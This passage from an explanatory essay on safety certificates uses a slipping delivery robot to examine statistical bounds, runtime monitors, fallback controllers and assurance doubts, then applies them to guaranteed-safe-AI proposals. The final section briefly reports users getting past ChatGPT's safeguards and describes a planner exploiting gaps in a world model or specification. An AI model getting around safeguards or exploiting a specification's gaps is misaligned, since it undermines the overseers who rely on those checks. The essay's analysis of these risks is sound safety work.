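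### Data can only invalidate a model

Control engineers reached a similar view. They often describe a machine by a set of models instead of a single one, with limits on the disturbances and on whatever the equations leave out. In 1992, Roy Smith and John Doyle asked whether any member of such a set could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the data invalidate the set; otherwise, a later experiment may still invalidate it. Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues developed a version of this test for measurements over time in 1994.

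Suppose a drone's model assumes that gusts can push the drone at most 10 centimetres off its predicted position in one step. A single accurately measured deviation of 12 centimetres shows that the model is wrong. A thousand hours of flight with no deviation above 10 centimetres don't prove that the limit holds, because the strongest gusts may not have come yet.

Engineers can also calculate the smallest violation that would let the model fit the data. On the mopped floors, the robot's slip rate after a slip is about 0.19, so some floors must have a slip rate at least that high. The average is 0.0209, so others must be at or below that. The tolerance η for merging these floors must therefore be at least 0.17 (the true value is 0.199). A certificate needs the largest violation that is still possible, which this calculation does not give.

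### Putting an upper limit on a violation

An ordinary test accepts a premise unless the data contradict it, so a false premise is more likely to pass when the log is small. For a certificate, engineers should instead calculate how large the violation could still be given the data, and accept the premise only if that amount is small enough.

For the robot, the model with memory does this. Its certified bound is the upper limit for the first corridor times the upper limit for the second corridor after a slip. With one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits, each with an error probability of 0.005, typical logs give:

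| Log | Second slips after a first slip | Test at 1% | Upper limit on slip rate after a slip | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 crossings, unrelated slips | 0 of 10 | Passes | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| 500 crossings, mopped floors | 2 of 10 | Passes | 0.65 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 crossings, unrelated slips | 44 of 2,090 | Passes | 0.031 | 0.0007 |
| 100,000 crossings, mopped floors | 400 of 2,090 | Alarm | 0.21 | 0.0047 |

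Three of these logs pass the test, but their certified bounds differ by a factor of up to 40. Both mopped-floor bounds are above the true failure probability of 0.0040, including the one from the small log that passed. When the slips are unrelated and the log is large, using the same limits without assuming independence raises the bound only slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0007.

Statisticians use the same idea in equivalence tests. The analyst decides beforehand how large a violation is tolerable and accepts the premise only if the upper limit is below that size. If the engineers can tolerate a slip rate of 0.05 after a slip, only the third log in the table qualifies.

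Limits on the mixing time work similarly. *Function-Specific Mixing Times and Concentration Away from Equilibrium* (2016) constructs a confidence interval for a long-run average that remains valid when the analyst replaces the true mixing time with any upper bound T on it. If T doesn't depend on the desired precision, the half-width for n observations and error probability γ is

√( 8 · ln(2/γ) / (n/T − 1) ).

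With 100,000 crossings, γ = 0.005 and a T of only 10 crossings, the half-width is 0.069, more than twelve times what it would be if the crossings were independent. The certified bound for two unrelated corridors rises from 0.0007 to about 0.008. If T is an upper confidence limit computed from the log, δ must also cover the probability that this limit is wrong.

The log can put an upper bound on only some kinds of violation. The slip rate after a slip is an average over crossings like those in the tests, so more crossings narrow its interval. The tolerance η is a maximum over all detailed conditions, so its upper bound still has to come from outside the log.

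### Testing on the certificate's own data

Checking a premise on the log and then computing the certificate from the same log reuses the data. This barely weakens the guarantee if the engineers fixed a correct model in advance and issue a certificate only when a test with a 1% false-alarm rate passes. Coverage fails with probability at most 0.01 over all logs, and the test passes with probability at least 0.99, so coverage fails among the logs that pass with probability at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. If the engineers add memory to the model until a test passes, they are choosing a model and need the corrections for model selection.

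A weak test can also make a bad robot look better than it is. On the mopped floors, logs of 500 crossings contain two double slips on average, but those that pass the test average only 1.2. Estimating the failure rate from only the logs that passed therefore gives a figure about 40% too low. The bounds in the table avoid this selection bias if the engineers report them whether or not the test passes, because they keep δ to at most 0.01 over all logs.

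## Monitoring the premises while the system runs

The test log has no data on next month's floors, but the robot will collect some when it reaches them. A runtime monitor is a program that compares these observations with the model's predictions as they arrive. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) presents this kind of checking as a complement to model checking, because it analyses the run in progress instead of exploring a complete model in advance.

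With a monitor, the robot's certificate doesn't require the engineers to assume that the slip rates will stay the same for as long as the robot is in use. They need only assume that a change will do little harm before the monitor detects it and the robot stops. The amount of harm depends mainly on how long that takes.

### How a cumulative-sum detector works

The classic monitor is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The engineers choose a normal slip rate, here 2.09%, and a rate they want to detect, here 5%. The program then keeps a running score, starting at zero:

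1. A slip adds ln(0.05/0.0209) ≈ 0.872.
2. A passage through a corridor without a slip adds ln(0.95/0.9791) ≈ −0.030.
3. If the score falls below zero, the program sets it back to zero.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, here ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, the program raises an alarm.

The amounts are log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable an observation is at a slip rate of 5% than at 2.09%. As long as the rate is 2.09%, the score loses 0.011 per passage on average and keeps returning to zero. At 5%, it gains

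0.05 × 0.872 − 0.95 × 0.030 ≈ 0.015

per passage, so it takes about 460 passages, or 230 crossings, to reach the threshold. The robot now fails in 0.25% of crossings, so the engineers should expect about 0.6 failures before the alarm. The chance of at least one is about 40%. The delay also varies a lot from case to case, with a standard deviation of about 140 crossings. Even so, a robot that made 10,000 crossings on the slippery floors without a monitor would fail about 25 times.

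Resetting the score is essential because otherwise 5,000 crossings on good floors would lower it to about −113, and after the change it would need about 7,600 more crossings just to return to zero.

If both slip rates are known, no other detector with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites this result from earlier work. To get a faster alarm, the engineers have to accept more false alarms or measure something more informative than slips, such as small differences in wheel speed.

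### What the false-alarm guarantees assume

A threshold of ln 1000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 passages, or 500 crossings, before a false alarm. This bound is very loose. A standard approximation for the robot gives an average of about 130,000 passages.

A detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. One that raises an alarm at the first observation half the time, and otherwise waits for 2,000 observations, has an average of about 1,000 too. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that CUSUM and related methods satisfy a stronger condition: with a threshold of ln b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. To limit this chance to 1% over 10,000 passages, the engineers need a b of one million. That doubles the threshold and the delay, and they should then expect about 1.2 failures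 before the alarm.

Both guarantees assume that the normal slip rate is exactly 0.0209, but the certificate only places it between 0.0154 and 0.0264. The e-detectors that Shin and colleagues introduced solve this problem because their false-alarm guarantee holds for a whole class of normal conditions. For the robot, this only requires replacing 0.0209 with 0.0264 in the two formulas. The guarantee then holds as long as the probability of a slip, given everything that happened before, never exceeds 0.0264. The crossings need not be independent or have the same slip rate. The change also raises the average detection delay at a slip rate of 0.05 to about 400 crossings, during which one failure is expected.

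### Betting that something has changed

Other monitors don't need a normal slip rate at all. They test whether the observations are exchangeable, so that their order doesn't matter. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews the main method, the conformal martingale, which works like a series of bets:

1. Give each observation a score for how strange it is. For the robot, a slip scores 1 and a passage without a slip scores 0.
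2. Compute a p-value for each new observation, which is the share of all observations so far that are stranger, with ties broken at random. If the observations are independent and come from one distribution, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever that distribution is.
3. Let an imaginary gambler with one euro bet that the p-values are not spread evenly. The bets must be fair, so that the gambler gains nothing on average if they are.
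4. Raise an alarm when the gambler's capital reaches c euros. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/c.

A slip produces a p-value below about 0.0209, and any other passage produces a larger one. A suitable bet multiplies the capital by 2.39 when the p-value is at most 0.0209 and by 0.97 otherwise, which are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM score. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) prove in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* that, before any change, capital from such bets behaves exactly like the likelihood ratio for known distributions, even though the method assumes only independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

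The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how good the bets are, but detection does. Evidence of a change can also fade as results from after the change become part of the comparison. In one simulation, the probability of a 1 rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after 1,000 observations, and the capital grew at first but then levelled off for this reason. With 200,000 passages in the robot's log, the effect is negligible over a few hundred new passages, though slow wear gives it more time to build up.

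*Testing exchangeability* (2021) shows that for sequences with only two outcomes, such as slip and no slip, tests based on nonnegative supermartingales have no power when the gambler sees the sequence itself. In these tests, the gambler's capital cannot grow on average at any constant slip rate. Conformal martingales avoid the problem because the gambler sees only the randomized p-values. The paper instead uses an e-process, whose expected value must be at most one at every constant slip rate, whenever an observer decides to stop. One way to construct an e-process is to divide the probability of the observed sequence under some alternative by the highest probability that any constant slip rate gives it.

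### A change that the slip counter misses

Suppose slips in the two corridors were unrelated during the tests, but cleaners now mop both floors before 10% of crossings. The dry floors have become less slippery, so the average slip rate is still 2.09%. As in the earlier example, the robot slips twice in 0.40% of crossings, nearly six times the certified bound.

The CUSUM score still falls by 0.011 per passage on average, because it depends only on how often the robot slips. The robot fails about once in 250 crossings, but the alarm goes off only when enough slips happen to cluster together to push the score over the threshold, which typically takes many thousands of crossings.

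The engineers could add a second detector that scores each crossing by whether the robot slipped twice. Its score rises by about 0.0053 per crossing after the change, so it reaches the same threshold after about 1,300 crossings and five failures. A monitor protects only against the departures it measures, so the engineers have to think of each one beforehand.

An exchangeability test can also miss a premise that was already false during testing. If the cleaners had mopped in the same way during the tests, nothing would have changed between testing and use, so the test would have raised no alarm even though the five-state certificate was wrong from the first day.

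Missing states can also mislead a monitor that estimates risk directly. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) built monitors for situations such as a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway. Their monitor learns an interval model, which is a set of models whose probabilities lie within learned ranges, and reports the highest collision risk that any model in the set gives for the observations so far. If the set contains the true model, the reported risk is never lower than that of an ideal monitor, which knows the true model and sees the same observations. In a test with two robots, a monitor that used single estimated probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the interval monitor almost never did. When the researchers withheld some state variables, however, the interval monitor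 was no longer guaranteed to converge to the ideal monitor, and in one benchmark, based on snakes and ladders, it also underestimated the risk.

### Measured delays

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly monitors detected that a neural network's predictions had become unreliable. They changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes in three public data sets and repeated each experiment 200 times. The table compares a conformal martingale with a method that directly tracks how often the network's prediction intervals miss the true value. Both had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

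| Data set | Average delay, conformal martingale | Average delay, tracking misses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115 observations | 475 observations |
| Bicycle rentals | 192 observations | 608 observations |
| Superconductors | 170 observations | 813 observations |

The martingale was at least three times as fast on every data set. Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled only the average time to a false alarm. The two methods then had delays of 102 and 111 observations on medical spending, and both had a delay of 157 on bicycle rentals. A monitor's speed therefore depends partly on which false-alarm guarantee its users require.

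The study also shows that a monitor that checks only the inputs can miss important changes. If a hospital uses a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a new microbe could make children much more vulnerable without changing which patients arrive, so a monitor of patients' ages would not detect the change. Prinster and colleagues run an input-only monitor alongside one that also checks outcomes, and compare the two to diagnose what has changed. The second monitor requires someone to supply the true outcomes.

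The monitor's own guarantee was also missing a premise. The first four versions of the paper claimed the p-values were independent in general, but a counterexample with three observations disproved this. The corrected theorem allows each new observation to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say their experiments are unaffected because the case they tested satisfies this condition.

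### What has to happen after an alarm

An alarm doesn't make a robot safe unless something safe can take over. Engineers often use the simplex architecture for this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simpler fallback controller with safety guarantees, and a decision module that switches to the fallback when the first controller's actions may be unsafe. The module can switch back once the system is safe and stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, using as its fallback a fixed manoeuvre in which the plane rolls and pulls up.

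The module must switch to the fallback controller while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a state from which the fallback controller can keep the system within the recoverable states from then on. Since the system keeps moving between checks, designers leave a margin. If a drone flies at up to 2 metres per second and the module checks it every 0.1 seconds, the module must switch controllers at least 0.2 metres before the drone reaches the edge of the recoverable region.

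For the robot, a fallback could be to stop after any slip in the first corridor and wait for help. If a sensor detects every such slip, this prevents the second slip whatever the slip rates are, and the robot stops in about 2,090 of 100,000 crossings. If the sensor misses one slip in 20, independently of whether the robot slips again, a robot with a slip rate of 5% fails with probability 0.05 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0001, well below the certified bound of 0.0007. Once the robot has entered the second corridor after a slip, it may no longer be recoverable, because braking could itself make it slip again.

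A CUSUM alarm ends the certificate, after which the engineers can withdraw the robots or make them stop after every slip until there are new data. The alarm is far too slow to protect a single crossing.

The simplex guarantee has premises too. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), it holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state and both the fallback controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system crash can disable both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that a safety case must examine shared sensors, power supplies and processors, and show that detection comes early enough for the fallback to work. In one of its examples, a car moves from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. If engineers had tested the fallback's braking only on dry roads, the fallback would depend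 on the same premise that had just failed.

A learned world model can also be wrong about which states are recoverable. The monitor that Seo and colleagues built for their simulated car correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When they raised the threshold for acceptable uncertainty by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

### Guarantees with an expiry date

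Instead of certifying a robot for a year, engineers can certify it for a week and renew the certificate using recent crossings. (People dispute whether a promise that lapses after an alarm should still be called a "guarantee".) The customer might again tolerate a failure probability of 0.001, which corresponds to a slip rate of 0.0316 in both corridors. If so, and if the slip rate is still about 0.0209, engineers using Clopper–Pearson limits need about 1,700 recent crossings to certify the robot at 99% confidence.

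Each renewal has its own chance of being wrong, so the engineers have to divide δ among all 52 renewals in a year. With a total δ of 0.01, this raises the requirement to about 3,500 crossings per renewal. If the robot makes fewer crossings than that in a week, the engineers have to include older data, which may no longer describe the floors. They still need an outside limit on how much the slip rate can rise before the next renewal.

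Some control systems renew their guarantees much more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes "proofs-on-demand", in which a running system verifies a proposed sequence of commands. If the calculation takes too long, the system uses a stored sequence known to be safe. This gives the main controller more freedom, but small onboard computers may miss their deadlines.

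### When an alarm comes too late

An expected 0.6 failures before the alarm may be acceptable if a failure dents the robot, but probably not if it could kill someone. Lowering the CUSUM threshold to ln 10 reduces the expected number of failures to about 0.2, but causes a false alarm roughly every 500 crossings.

Monitoring can still prevent an irreversible accident that has warning signs. In the building with five corridors and a rare oil leak, a rule that stops the robot after its second slip would prevent the failure on the first oily crossing. On dry floors, the rule would stop the robot only about once in 100,000 crossings.

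No such rule helps if the robot is carrying a flask of toxic gas that breaks at the first slip, because the accident is the first evidence that the floor has changed. The engineers have to make the flask unbreakable or keep the robot out of the building.

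## Stating the claim with its conditions and remaining doubt

Tests on the log and monitors on the robot can expose some false premises, but whoever approves the robot will usually still have doubts. The certificate doesn't account for these doubts, because the 99% and the bound of 0.0007 both depend on the premises being true. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to add such doubts to a calculated risk.

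They were interested in catastrophes that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the scientists' argument is sound. The calculation gives only the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. The possible flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one. The same doubt would hardly change a reported risk of 10%.

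### How often arguments turn out to be flawed

Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to P(not A). In a large biomedical database the rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that it would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower limit, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Slips in arithmetic seem to be more common. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from two leading journals had errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures come largely from medicine, so they suggest an order of magnitude at best for a verification certificate.

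The paper also separates three places where an argument can fail: the theory, the model and the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The robot's certificate likewise rests on a secure theorem and a questionable model. Its calculation could also be wrong, for example because of a bug in the verifier, and the theorem's four premises don't cover such errors.

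### The particle colliders

The paper's main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists considered whether collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States could produce "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They used the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

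The argument turned out to have a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw revealed no danger, but nobody could have relied on that result before they did the work.

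Ord and colleagues calculated what someone would have to believe to approve the Large Hadron Collider. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the collider kills all 6.5 billion people alive at the time must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for such a low figure and asked for further analysis.

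Some people objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. The reply was that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses cancel out. This reply depends heavily on judging which mechanisms are plausible. That is easy enough for the robot, because wet floors and worn wheels are known to cause slips, and a robot that stays switched off doesn't slip.

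The paper also applies this reasoning to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that its argument is wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value, the overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported one.

### A 5% doubt about the robot's states

Suppose an auditor has seen the slip counts for each corridor but not the number of double slips, and puts the chance that the five states are wrong at 5%. If the auditor thinks that the alternative is the mopped floors, where the robot fails with probability 0.0040, the overall figure is

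0.95 × 0.0007 + 0.05 × 0.0040 ≈ 0.0009.

If the auditor knows nothing about the alternative, the robot might fail every time in it. The overall figure can then be as high as

0.95 × 0.0007 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

The doubt is 5% in both cases, but the second result is almost sixty times the first. Lowering the certified bound to zero would barely change the second result. What matters most is how badly the robot could do if the premise fails, and the certificate contains no information about that. (Both results leave out δ, which can add up to 0.01 at a confidence level of 99%.)

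Safety engineers use the same formula. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) takes it from a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency report, which uses it to combine the risk if a safety argument is correct with the risk if it isn't.

### Assuming the worst

This problem arose when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software that protects the reactor was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. After a review of the whole plant, regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection.

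Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked when it is legitimate to be fairly confident in a strong claim and then treat a weaker one as certain. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the expert for a single statement, such as "I have a doubt of x that the failure probability is below y". Of all the prior distributions that agree with this statement, the method uses the least favourable one. Before any further evidence, this distribution gives a failure probability of

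x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0007, the formula gives the 0.05 from above. To treat a bound of one failure in 1,000 as certain, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a bound of one in 10,000.

Successful operation quickly lowers the worst case because it rules out the most extreme alternatives. If the robot makes 100 new crossings without a failure, the worst case falls from 0.05 to about 0.0009. Those crossings rule out a world where the robot fails every time, but they don't rule out the mopped floors, where it would get through 100 crossings about two times in three.

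This result requires the new crossings to be independent and representative of later use, the kinds of premise the auditor was worried about. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the method to assessors who doubt independence. Their model includes the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, all the tests have the same outcome, so a hundred successes provide no more evidence than one. If the robot made its 100 crossings in a single day and the state of the floor gave them all the same outcome, the worst case falls only to about 0.014. After applying their method to a nuclear protection system, Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make such assessments "extremely optimistic".

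### A second argument for the same claim

Supporting the claim with a second argument that relies on different premises also reduces the doubt. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, argued that any such holes would decay and that, if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge. Even if both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars struck by cosmic rays showed that holes able to consume the Earth quickly don't form.

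Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much confidence a second argument, or "leg", adds. In their example, a protection system passes 4,602 tests without a failure, and engineers also prove that the software meets its specification. The testing leg relies on an oracle to decide whether each test succeeded, and the proof relies on the specification being right. If the specification is wrong, the oracle may well be wrong too, so the two legs can fail together.

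Under one set of assumed beliefs, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 and both together left 0.045, whereas multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 0.014. Under another set, in which errors in the specification and the oracle tended to occur together, the legs left doubts of 0.12 and 0.074 separately and 0.062 together, so the second leg added very little.

Tests without a failure can even reduce confidence in a claim. For one unusual set of beliefs, 17,921 such tests lowered confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because so long a run made it more plausible that the oracle was missing failures. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs.

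The robot's engineers already have a second line of evidence in their log, because they can count the failures. If slips in the two corridors are unrelated, about 44 of the 100,000 crossings fail. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper limit of about 0.0006 on the failure probability with 99% confidence, whatever the states are. On the mopped floors, the 400 failures give a limit of 0.0045, and an auditor would see at once that the two lines of evidence conflict.

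However, both legs use the same robots, floors and records, so worn wheels or missing uploads could make both wrong. The direct count also works only because failures are fairly common. In the building with five corridors, the certified bound was 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but 100,000 crossings without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most about 5 in 100,000.

### Writing the doubts down

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, together with the evidence. Engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, and the robot provides an example of each:

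- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as 400 failures in the log.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as robots that upload their records only on arrival.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning, such as multiplying two slip rates when both floors may be wet at once.

People who build a case that a system is safe tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building such cases, therefore makes a documented search for defeaters part of the work. It also suggests writing a countercase, which argues that the system is *not* safe.

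In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form that records, for each defeater, who found it and how, the assumptions behind it, its severity, where it applies, what the engineers did about it, what risk remains, and what should prompt another review. They based the form on 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but have not yet tested whether it helps auditors find more problems.

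A list of defeaters doesn't give an overall risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) evaluates the defeaters to obtain an additional doubt about the claim, and someone has to choose a number for that doubt.

### Whether a number for doubt means anything

Many people think such numbers are spuriously precise. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a critique by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found implausible results. In one case, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Surveys and interviews have also found that practitioners have little enthusiasm for such methods.

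Bloomfield and Rushby answer that words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, however, managers relied on low calculated risks although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking the logic first and using the numbers mainly to explore what would happen if they were different.

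The critics are right about the auditor's 5%. Nobody could defend it against 3% or 8%. But leaving the doubt out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero, which is harder still to defend. Sensitivity analysis avoids having to choose. The auditor varies the doubtful numbers and sees whether the decision changes. If the customer tolerates a failure probability of 0.001, the robot's figures are:

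| If the states are wrong | Failure probability then | Overall, 1% doubt | Overall, 5% doubt | Overall, 20% doubt | Largest acceptable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopped floors in 10% of crossings | 0.0040 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 9% |
| Floors always wet | 0.04 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | 0.0086 | 0.8% |
| Nothing known | 1 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.20 | 0.03% |

With the last column, the auditor only has to judge whether the doubt is below 9%, which is easier than estimating it, and many people could do that after looking at the cleaners' timetable. If nothing is known about the alternative, the doubt has to be below 0.03%. Hardly anyone could honestly claim that, so the engineers need to find out how bad the alternative could be. Ord and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about the Large Hadron Collider when they asked what the unknown probabilities would have to be. But the method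 covers only the alternatives someone has thought of.

### A model certificate

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that assurance requires explicit reasoning about assumptions and about the conditions under which a safety claim remains valid, and that world models built for prediction usually leave these out. A certificate can state them. Suppose the engineers tested 100 robots for a month, with 1,000 crossings each, and found that slips in the two corridors were unrelated. A brochure might reduce the result to one line:

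"The robot is safe: we are 99% certain that it fails in at most 7 of 10,000 crossings."

The table sets this line beside a fuller certificate:

| Item | Model certificate | One-line version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The 100 tested robots, with their present wheels, in the two tested corridors | "The robot", anywhere |
| Claim | On average, at most 10 failures in 10,000 crossings until the certificate expires | At most 7, with no time limit |
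| Certified bound | 0.0007 under test conditions, which leaves a margin for wear | 0.0007, as if conditions never changed |
| δ | 0.01: if the premises hold, at most 1 in 100 repetitions of the tests would give a false bound | 99% certainty about this robot |
| Premises | Seven, with evidence (below) | None |
| Remaining doubt | Spills and sabotage, which the tests did not include | None |
| Expiry | Six weeks after the last test crossing, or at once after a monitor alarm or any change to wheels, floors, cleaning or fleet size | None |

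The second part of the certificate lists what the claim depends on:

| Premise | Evidence | Violation that could overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in the two corridors are unrelated | 44 double slips, as predicted; direct limit of 0.0006 | A slip rate above 0.038 after a first slip |
| The log is complete | An outside counter and the log both show 100,000 crossings | About 30 missing records, if all were failures |
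| No robot has worn wheels | Inspection; slips spread evenly across the robots | One robot with a slip rate of 0.2 |
| The engineers fixed the analysis in advance | A dated plan, lodged with the auditor | A choice among more than 20 million listed analyses, or any choice made after reading the log |
| The floors wear slowly | Specialists' limit of 0.0025 a month on the rise in slip rate | A slip rate above 0.0316 in both corridors |
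| The floors are dry during use | The customer's agreement to mop only at night; a moisture sensor | Wet floors in more than 0.8% of crossings |
| The calculation is correct | A second team's independent calculation | A true bound more than 0.0003 higher |

The last column shows where an auditor's time is best spent. Trying a few dozen listed analyses would do no harm here, while a single robot with worn wheels could make the claim false. Each entry assumes that the other premises hold and that the floors have not changed since the tests. Wear uses up the same margin, so by the sixth week a much smaller violation would be enough to make the claim false.

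The engineers could also choose a smaller δ, but that would raise the certified bound and leave less margin for wear. With a δ of one in 100,000, the certificate would expire about two and a half weeks after the tests unless the engineers collected more data.

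## Applying the checks to proposals for guaranteed safe AI

The robot's certificate combines a description of the floors, a limit on failures and a calculation that connects the two. Some AI researchers want the same for systems far more capable than a delivery robot. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use that name for a family of approaches with the following parts:

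- A world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. Its weakest form is an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing power grows. Verification doesn't require understanding the AI system, because the verifier can check the system's outputs against the world model.

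The paper argues that testing can't provide a high-confidence guarantee. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In another example, an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The confidence level is only 63%, because a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would still pass the test 37% of the time. Even this conclusion would no longer be justified if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

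### What the definition demands

By definition, the world model of a guaranteed safe system should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and overstate them where feasible. A system can therefore be called guaranteed safe only if the premise that its model has the correct states holds. On mopped floors, the robot's five-state certificate would not qualify, because the model leaves out wetness. But the calculation would look the same, and the verifier would accept it.

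The paper also uses a multiplication like the robot's. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² uses. One of the paper's examples is a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor. Fog could make a camera and a laser scanner miss the same pedestrian, just as mopping makes both corridors slippery. Dalrymple and colleagues state the independence condition, but a person checking it has to think of fog to notice that it fails.

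They are more direct about whether the dynamics will stay the same. They say in a footnote that readers should assume distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They use this as an argument against relying on tests, but it applies just as much to a world model learned from data. To address the problem, they propose recording in the model where it applies and how uncertain its parts are, and making the relevant parts open to audit or monitoring during use.

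Unlike the two-corridor robot, a capable AI system searches for good plans. This search is harmless if the uncertainty set contains the truth, but it can be dangerous if the model omits a hazard. If the model overlooks a serious hazard in one plan out of 100, a plan picked at random has a 1% chance of containing such a hazard. But a planner that selects the quickest plan that passes verification may choose a hazardous one nearly every time if the hazards lie along the shortcuts. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect when a strong optimizer works against an imperfect safety specification.

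### How they grade world models

The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone succeeded in building it. The last column adds a version for the robot:

| Level | World model | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past crossings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
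| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes specific human-made models seriously enough | A program that proposes slip models and gives reasonable weight to the engineers' own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The five states, approved by floor specialists |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Slip rates derived from the physics of rubber and tiles |
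| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands more than a set speed, whatever the sensors report |

The level describes how people made and checked a model, so a model at a high level can still be wrong. The engineers chose the five states because nobody had mentioned the mopping, and the floor specialists could approve them for the same reason.

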